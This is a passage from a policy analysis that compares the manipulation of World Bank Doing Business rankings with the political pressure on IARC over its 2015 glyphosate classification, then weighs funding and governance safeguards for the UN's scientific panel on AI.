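The investigators had strong evidence that the bank's leaders wanted a better rank for China, but weaker evidence of why. Their main witness on motive, the senior director, said that Georgieva had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital talks. He was interpreting a remark made almost four years earlier. The investigators' report elsewhere quotes it as "part for multilateralism", which suggests that the wording came from memory and not from a written record.

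The timing also fits, and the director admitted that the team had made "judgment calls" to suit geopolitical considerations. But the investigators cite no document that links China's rank to its capital contribution, and no Chinese threat to withhold money. They write that they do not mean to imply that Chinese officials acted improperly, because governments often take a legitimate interest in their rank. Some evidence may be missing, because the bank wipes an employee's phone when the employee leaves or gets a new one.

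The bank had other reasons to please China, which was its third-largest shareholder and had complained for months. The capital talks probably made the bank's leaders more anxious, but the evidence does not show that they would have accepted 85th place for China if there had been no talks.

By the time the investigation became public, Georgieva was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a statement from the IMF (2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She had denied asking Djankov to get involved, and he denied revising the report. The investigators believed the staff who contradicted them, partly because emails and building records showed that Djankov was at the bank during a period he claimed to have spent mostly in London.

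The IMF's executive board met eight times on the matter and heard twice from both the investigators and Georgieva, according to MercoPress (2021). *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021) reports that the board decided the information "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her. The board was deciding whether to keep its own managing director. It did not dispute that World Bank staff had changed China's figures.

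The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* on 16 September, the day it released the investigation. It had also commissioned audits and an outside review of the method, so the scandal may not have been the only reason.

### Changes made for other reasons

The investigators found more altered data in the 2020 edition. Saudi Arabia was paying the bank for advice, including on matters the rankings measured. A draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director, told the team to move Jordan down. When a check confirmed Jordan's figures, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

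Machen and colleagues concluded that Djankov probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia for its role at the bank, including its advisory contracts. The financial link was more direct than in China's case, because a better rank would have made the bank's advice look worth buying. But Djankov had also publicly predicted that Saudi Arabia's results would improve, so he may have wanted to be proved right.

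Djankov lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points in the same edition. The investigators found no financial motive for this. He distrusted the country's government and did not believe it had made reforms that his own team had confirmed.

The bank's problem therefore went beyond its dependence on large members. Many of the rules about late changes were unwritten, so employees could not point to one that a manager had broken. Most of those interviewed said they feared retaliation from Djankov, and some on short-term contracts thought they could lose the right to stay in the United States if they lost their jobs. These conditions let a senior manager change a number to please a funder or to settle a grudge.

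### The glyphosate classification

Sixteen outside scientists met at IARC's headquarters in Lyon in March 2015 to assess five substances, including glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. They placed glyphosate in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence that it causes cancer in people, sufficient evidence that it does so in animals, and strong evidence that it damages genetic material.

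The classification describes a hazard, meaning that a substance can cause cancer under some conditions. It does not estimate the risk to someone who eats treated food or sprays a garden. Glyphosate is in the same category as red meat, but this does not mean they are equally dangerous.

IARC's staff had less control over the text than the World Bank's managers had over the rankings. In a letter to Congress, the agency's director, Christopher Wild (2017), explained that outside scientists draft the text and agree on it together, and that staff neither write nor revise it. The scientists follow criteria that IARC published in 2006, which limit them to publicly available research. A Monsanto observer could read the drafts and speak at the meeting, but not write the evaluation.

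An advisory group had recommended more than 80 substances for review over the following five years, and the cancer agency's staff chose glyphosate and four others for the Lyon meeting.

### Scientific objections

Several regulators disagreed with the result. In November 2015, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later reached a similar view. The head of EFSA attributed part of the disagreement to the "screening aim" of IARC's system, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016). That cannot be the whole explanation, because EFSA also assessed the hazard and reached a different conclusion.

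Robert Tarone, a former statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, told a congressional committee that IARC had used data that supported its conclusion and ignored other data, sometimes from the same study (Agri-Pulse, *IARC criticized, defended at House Science hearing*). He also criticised the classification in a journal article, *On the International Agency for Research on Cancer classification of glyphosate* (Tarone, 2018). If he was right, the fault lay in how the scientists read the evidence, which the rules on independence could not have corrected.

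Critics also objected that Aaron Blair, who chaired the meeting, had known of newer, unpublished data from the Agricultural Health Study that might have changed the outcome. The study has followed people in Iowa and North Carolina since the 1990s, and its published results showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The scientists in Lyon considered those results but decided they did not outweigh the links found in other studies.

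The group could not have used that data under IARC's rules. In a second letter to Congress, Wild (2018) added that, according to Blair's sworn testimony, nothing Monsanto's lawyers had shown him had changed his opinion. A 2017 update of the study again found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Wild declined to speculate about whether the update would have altered the classification.

The rule on published research lets outsiders check the evidence and stops a company from swaying the meeting with results that nobody else has seen. But it can leave a classification out of date soon after publication. The critics therefore had a reasonable case for a new evaluation, whatever their motives.

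### Threats from Congress

In November 2017, Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, and a colleague wrote to IARC and the US health department. They cited press reports of "data deletion, manipulation, and potential conflicts of interest", according to the committee's *SST Committee Investigates Potential Conflicts of Interest* (2017).

Wild replied that most of the deletions concerned a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist. The draft had repeated the article's conclusions, but the group removed them because it decided it didn't have enough information to check them. The published version still described the article. Wild declined to send witnesses to a hearing and invited the congressmen to Lyon.

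In December, Smith and two colleagues warned that Congress might "reconsider" US funding if IARC did not show more transparency. The agency had received more than $48 million from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) since 1985, according to *US House science committee warns IARC it 'may reconsider taxpayer funding'*, a news item from the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that supports agricultural biotechnology. According to the same item, a committee aide said the target was the programme that classifies substances, not the whole agency. The threat was more explicit than anything the investigators found at the World Bank.

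In January 2018, Wild replied, thanking the NIH for its "valuable support" and defending the classification. He refused to release drafts, noting that the US National Research Council also keeps its drafts confidential. After a hearing in February, members of the House Appropriations Committee proposed stopping NIH payments until IARC made reforms, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Facing accusations that its cancer designations are politicized* (2018).

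*Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2018) reported that the United States was then giving IARC about $2 million a year. The committee's proposal to cut this funding did not end American support, and the NIH was still among the agency's major funders in 2025, according to IARC's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (2026). IARC kept glyphosate in Group 2A.

Defenders of the agency blamed industry for the pressure. The commentary *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018) describes the congressional intervention as part of a campaign by those with an economic interest in the findings. Monsanto had such an interest, since people with cancer were suing it over Roundup. But a criticism can be correct even if a company promotes it, so Tarone's argument still has to be answered with evidence from the studies.

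Congress was also entitled to ask how IARC was spending public money. But the committee's threat endangered the agency's neutrality because it tied future payments to a dispute over one result. IARC could have met the demand for transparency without changing the classification, but its staff would have known which finding had prompted the threat.

### The American retreat since 2024

The United States has since put IARC under greater financial strain, though it is not clear that glyphosate was the reason. It paid none of the €1.66 million it owed for 2025 and had €2.8 million in unpaid dues at the end of the year, according to IARC's *Financial Report, Report of the External Auditor, and Financial Statements* (2026). After the US left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, the NIH began cutting its ties with IARC, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International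 Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026) reported. The wider US retreat from the WHO is enough to explain that decision.

But the American government also objects to the agency's findings. In its June 2026 *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans*, the US health department (HHS) accused IARC of "advancing politicized narratives" that people often cite in American legal disputes. HHS gave red meat as its example and did not mention glyphosate.

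IARC has tried to keep the United States as a member. In an April 2026 document on the benefits of membership, IARC (2026) told the country that belonging gave it "both influence and reach". It described influence through governance, experts and long-term support for major programmes, not through control of findings. Advertising influence was still awkward for an agency that depends on its reputation for independence.

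The United States kept its seat on IARC's governing council despite its debts. In May 2026, it declined to adopt an updated procedure for coordinating the cancer classifications with the WHO. Several members supported the procedure, but without consensus the council only took note of it, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026). The American representative also argued that IARC should not spend money on evaluations that duplicate those of international food-safety committees. If the agency followed that advice, it could leave some pesticides and food additives off its list without any scientist having to change what they wrote.

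There is no obvious sign that the missing money has softened IARC's conclusions. In 2025, its outside experts classified automotive gasoline as a definite cause of cancer, a finding the oil industry probably did not welcome.

### Staff-written and expert-written findings

| | World Bank, 2017 | IARC, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the finding | The bank's staff | Outside scientists |
| Method | Published, but with unwritten rules on late changes | Criteria published in 2006 |
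| Size of the payer | China held less than 5% of the votes | The US gave about $2 million a year |
| When the pressure came | Before publication | After publication |
| Result | China moved from 85th to 78th | Classification unchanged |

The most useful difference between the two cases is who could change the findings. Georgieva and Kim were the ranking team's superiors, so their anxiety about China could affect the data within days. Wild was under pressure too, but he had not written the classification and could not simply tell his staff to edit it. He would have had to overrule the scientists or convene a new group, and either would have been hard to hide.

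Criteria fixed in advance also helped IARC. Wild could answer a complaint about unpublished data by citing a rule set nine years before the glyphosate meeting. At the World Bank, the published method left room for judgement, and the team used it to improve China's rank.

The size of a member's contribution explains less of the pressure. China had a small share of the votes at the World Bank, but the bank wanted its cooperation on a particular deal. According to IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026), the agency divides 70% of its dues equally among members and the rest by economic capacity, which limits its reliance on any one of them. The American share was about 7% in 2025, the same as China's and Japan's and far below the American share of the climate panel's income in 2024. But IARC also relies on research grants, so it could lose more than the American dues if the United States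 left.

Timing may have mattered as much as authorship. China's officials complained while the ranking was a draft, whereas Congress threatened IARC's money more than two years after the glyphosate decision. The IARC case therefore shows that the agency could withstand pressure to reverse a finding, but not what its staff would have done if the threat had come before they chose glyphosate for review. They might have picked another substance or invited more cautious scientists, and readers could not have detected this self-censorship from the text.

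The UN AI Panel is more like IARC than the World Bank because its experts decide the findings, though UN staff help with the drafting.

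## Ways to limit a funder's influence on an AI panel

IARC kept its glyphosate classification partly because the people who worried about its funding did not write its findings. Some proposals for an AI panel would make its funding harder to withdraw or restrict to a particular subject, while others would make it harder to change the panel's text unnoticed.

### Assessed contributions and the UN's cash shortage

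If the UN paid for its AI panel from members' assessed contributions, no donor could threaten to stop a gift over a finding. A government could withhold its dues, but that would hurt everything the UN does. IARC and the ozone panels already rely partly on such dues. A panel costing $10 million a year would take about 0.3% of the $3.3 billion UN budget proposed for 2027.

The objection is that the UN can't count on the money. In July 2026 its finance chief said it had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, and China owed about $430 million for the current one. The United States has since planned to pay some of its debt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. But Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*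 (2026) reported in October that the UN had already had to cut 3,116 posts. The panel would compete for cash with every other programme.

Assessed contributions would also change which governments the panel depends on. The United States and China must contribute 22% and 20% of the UN budget, and they have more at stake in what the panel writes about AI than its present donors do. The panel's opponents could try to cut its budget every year in a committee where all 193 UN member states sit.

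A mixture of dues and gifts might be safer. Daugirdas (2021) points out that gifts can make an organisation less vulnerable when members withhold their dues. Dues could pay for a few permanent staff, so that a report would appear even if gifts fell, and gifts could pay for meetings and travel.

### Pooled money and the research on earmarks

Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a common pool because earmarked gifts can influence a panel's choice of subjects. But donors like earmarks, so a fund that refuses them will probably collect less.

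Some of the UN's early aid programmes refused contributions earmarked for specific purposes. The UN began changing those rules in the 1960s, after the Netherlands and Sweden offered earmarked money (Graham 2024, *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*). Neither country meant to take control away from the UN's governing bodies, but by 2021 donors had earmarked 61% of the UN's $60 billion in funding. *Money and multilateralism* (Graham 2015) argues that such restrictions move decisions from members acting together to single donors. When a body doesn't control its own spending, equal votes give its members less influence over what it does.

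Getting funders to give more unrestricted money has proved difficult. In 2018 governments promised the UN more of it, but the unrestricted share of voluntary funding then fell. The WHO created a category for unrestricted gifts around 2004, but these made up only 4% of voluntary contributions in 2016–17, according to Daugirdas.

Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, measured how earmarks affect an organisation's work by comparing 7,571 aid projects at five organisations between 1990 and 2020. At the World Bank, evaluators rated the bank's own performance 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects, on a six-point scale, and these projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise. Donors might have earmarked money for projects that were weak anyway, so the researchers used how popular each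 type of loan was with donors to predict which projects would have earmarked money. They still found a negative effect.

The drop in ratings is small, though, and among the other four organisations it was statistically significant only at the African Development Bank. The increase in supervision costs is more striking. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, suggest one reason for such costs, noting that in 2016 the WHO wrote 3,000 interim and final reports for individual donors. They analysed 64 outside assessments of 32 organisations and found that those with more earmarked money scored worse on planning, managing and learning from their work. A one-standard-deviation rise in earmarking was associated with a fall of more than a third of a standard deviation in these scores. They found no effect on the results the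 organisations achieved.

*Core funding and the performance of international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria, 2025) covers up to 3,590 UN development projects in 128 countries. Projects with a larger share of unrestricted money had less funding overall but met more of their objectives.

Bernhard Reinsberg co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent of one another. The studies measure how well organisations run aid projects, not whether scientists' findings favour a donor. For an AI panel, they mainly support the practical argument that a small secretariat cannot write separate reports for every donor and still give the panel's authors much help.

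### Longer pledges and a ceiling on each donor

A donor that has promised money for several years cannot easily punish one unwelcome report by cutting the next payment. France made the IPCC such a promise in 2018. Three-year pledges to the UN AI Panel would match its members' terms. But parliaments usually approve spending each year, so a new government may not keep its predecessor's promise.

A panel with long pledges and no earmarks could still depend on one large donor. Daugirdas suggests limiting the share of a project that any donor may pay for, or requiring a minimum number of donors. Some WHO offices already try to avoid relying on a single donor for their work on health standards. But the practice is informal, and the WHO's published accounts are not detailed enough for outsiders to check whether it works.

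A ceiling on each donor's share of the budget can reduce a panel's funding. Suppose one donor offers $4 million and the others give $6 million in total. Under a 25% ceiling, the panel could accept only $2 million of the large gift, a quarter of the resulting $8 million budget. It would lose the remaining $2 million unless smaller donors gave more. The ceiling would also have to apply to donated staff and premises. Otherwise, Britain could keep supplying most of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat without breaching it.

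Strict rules may also drive donors to less strict organisations, which is a serious risk when money is short. Contributions to international development organisations fell by 15% in 2024, according to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*.

The UN panel could refuse money from AI developers, just as the WHO does not accept money from companies for its standard-setting work. The panel's founding resolution allows gifts from AI developers, but none of them is among its named donors, so the rule would not cost it any funding at present.

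### How long a reserve lasts

A reserve gives a body time to replace a donor that leaves, so it is under less pressure to please that donor. In a hypothetical example, a body spends its full income of $10 million a year and has a reserve of $6 million. If it loses a donor that provides 40% of its income, finds no replacement and keeps spending at the same rate, it must draw $4 million a year from the reserve, which will last 18 months. If the donor had provided 15%, the body would draw $1.5 million a year and the reserve would last four years.

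| Donor lost | Annual gap | How long $6 million lasts | Savings needed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 40% | $4 million | 18 months | $12 million |
| Pays 15% | $1.5 million | 4 years | $4.5 million |
| Both at once | $5.5 million | 13 months | $16.5 million |

If the smaller donor withdrew a year after the larger one, the body would have $2 million left, enough for a little over four months.

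Four years is enough time for the body to publish several annual reports and look for another donor. In 18 months it might publish only one, and its staff would know throughout that their jobs were at risk. Capping each donor's share of the funding makes the same savings last longer if a donor leaves. If no donor provides more than 25%, the savings could cover the loss of any one of them for at least 28 months.

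The IPCC has covered part of its costs from savings since the American payments stopped. But governments do not always let an organisation keep spare money. Until June 2026, the UN had to return unspent funds to its members, including money they had never paid in, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Donors may also see a large reserve as a reason to give less.

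An endowment would go further, because the panel could run on investment income instead of annual gifts. The United Nations University, whose staff help to draft the AI panel's reports, has an endowment that came largely from Japan. At a return of 4%, a panel spending $10 million a year would need $250 million. A donor able to give that much could ask for a great deal in the founding terms, and many of the most likely donors made their money in technology. Investing in an ordinary share fund would also give the panel a stake in AI companies, so the endowment's managers would have to exclude those companies.

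### Budgets that continue by default

None of these measures would have prevented the IPCC's budget deadlock, because any member could still have blocked the budget. A rule that last year's budget continues until members agree on a new one would remove most of that power. The European Union has such a rule. If its budget is late, it can generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month.

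Carrying over last year's budget when members can't agree on a new one gives them less reason to compromise, and those who want less spending gain from a delay whenever costs are rising. The IPCC expected to need about 11% more in 2027 than in 2026, so the 2026 budget would have paid for most of its work in 2027 but not all. IPCC members would also have to adopt the rule by consensus, and the governments that benefit from blocking the budget could refuse. The UN AI Panel has no plenary that votes on its budget, so it would need this protection only if governments created one.

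### Publishing drafts and recording dissent

Even a well-funded panel can weaken a sentence in its report under pressure. If the panel published the authors' draft beside the final version, readers could see what changed, as they already can with the IPCC's records. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence people submit and its responses to experts' comments.

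The responses matter because a changed number can look like an honest correction, as the World Bank's change to China's score would have. If the bank had required a written reason for every late change, the team would have had to invent one or give the real one.

Authors may write more cautiously if they know that strangers will read their early drafts, and IARC refused to release its drafts to Congress. A panel could limit this caution by publishing only the version it sends to outside reviewers, so authors could still change their minds in private. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that each working group publish its own preliminary reports before the main panel drafted the annual one. Readers could then compare what the specialists wrote with what the whole panel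 accepted.

Recording dissent helps when the pressure comes from inside the panel, or when a compromise hides a real disagreement. The International AI Safety Report recorded its Irish nominee's dissent in 2024, and the UN panel also allows recorded dissent. Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to explain how much agreement it requires before calling something a consensus. Morse and colleagues want the experts to include "all credible positions", but somebody must decide which positions are credible. A company that wanted to cast doubt on a finding would also benefit if its employee dissented. The panel should therefore print the dissenter's name and interests beside the objection. Naming dissenters can also discourage weak objections, as Saudi Arabia's retreat at the IPCC in 1995 suggests.

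### Declarations and recusal

Itemised declarations would let readers look for a member's conflicts of interest themselves. The European Medicines Agency already publishes them in full, and the WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings. Members would lose some privacy, which may put off good candidates.

The UN panel could easily disclose more about its donors. The WHO and the UN human rights office both publish what each donor gives, though Daugirdas notes that they leave out the detailed terms. The panel has published only donors' names, and Tucker and colleagues want it to add the amounts and conditions. Even full disclosure would not reveal unwritten understandings.

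A member who has declared an interest can still draft the passage it concerns. Tucker and colleagues therefore also propose a standing committee, like the IPCC's, with recusal rules that keep members with a conflict out of the relevant work. This is difficult for an AI panel because a developer's employee may know more about the company's newest models than anyone else on the panel. A sensible rule would let that person answer questions but not draft the passage or vote on it. Some of the committee should also come from outside the panel, so that panel members are not judged only by their colleagues.

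Morse and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that would have barred anyone currently working for a government or a company from the main group of experts. Up to three people with industry ties could have joined each working group of 15 to 20, and an industry council could have commented on drafts. This would have let the panel use company scientists' knowledge while keeping them away from the final text. But the ban on government employees seems too broad. Applied to the ozone science panel, it would have excluded two of the four co-chairs, and with them much of the expertise that made that panel useful.

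### Keeping fundraisers away from the text

The UN's digital office coordinates the AI panel's secretariat and has its own policy aims, so Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat kept firmly separate from the scientific work. The office also has an incentive to please its donors. In 2025 it had only a handful of secured posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*.

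A 2016 case shows why it matters who can change a finding. After threats to UN funding, then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen from a list of forces that had killed or injured children. Daugirdas quotes him explaining that he had to keep "all United Nations operations, particularly humanitarian operations, continuing". Ban could change the list because it was in his own report. The money at risk was for other UN programmes, so a protected budget for the people who compiled the list would not have helped.

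The UN panel's experts already control their own text. The panel could also bar anyone who raises money for it from seeing drafts or attending drafting meetings. IARC comes close to this by keeping its staff out of the writing. Such a rule would require extra staff, because a small secretariat often needs one person to do several jobs.

### Whether governments could approve an annual report

Line-by-line approval may be hard to fit into an annual AI report's schedule. The approval session itself is short: the IPCC's takes about a week, and one for a short AI summary might take less. But governments first need time to read and comment, and the authors need time to answer. Oweke points out that a full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. Some IPBES participants found even a two-year assessment too rushed, and an annual AI report would have half that time.

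The authors would also have to stop adding evidence months before publication. This would be a particular problem in AI, where the International AI Safety Report needed two updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions. Governments with few staff would have to review a new draft every year, so larger governments would probably have even more influence over the wording than they do at the IPCC.

A deadlock would do the most damage. IPCC members have argued over their timetable for almost three years, and an annual panel could miss several reports in a dispute that long. Approval by consensus therefore suits an annual report poorly, though governments could still use it for a page or two of general conclusions every few years.

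Morse and colleagues proposed a faster alternative, in which the UN would elect a council of 40 governments. Any member could add a footnote of dissent to the experts' report, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if every member voted. This would prevent a single government from removing a sentence, though 27 together could still remove a finding that embarrassed most of them. Approving the report would require the same majority, so any 14 governments could block approval. The scheme would be safer if the experts' text came out on a fixed date whatever the council decided.

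### The risk that governments ignore the panel

Oweke argues against such separation on the grounds that governments may ignore a panel they cannot influence. Morse and colleagues add that some political influence makes a report more likely to address what governments need, and that government support brings the report publicity.

This is a good argument for letting governments suggest questions and comment on drafts, but a weaker one for letting them approve the wording. Approving the wording did not stop the United States from leaving the IPCC. Governments have acted on the ozone panels' findings for more than three decades without ever negotiating the text. Those findings fed into the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews, so they reached people who had a decision to make.

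The UN AI Panel presents its reports to the General Assembly and to an annual meeting of governments on AI, but neither has to decide anything in response. Governments could agree to answer the main findings in writing within a few months. They would then have to read the report and explain any disagreements publicly, but they could not change it first.
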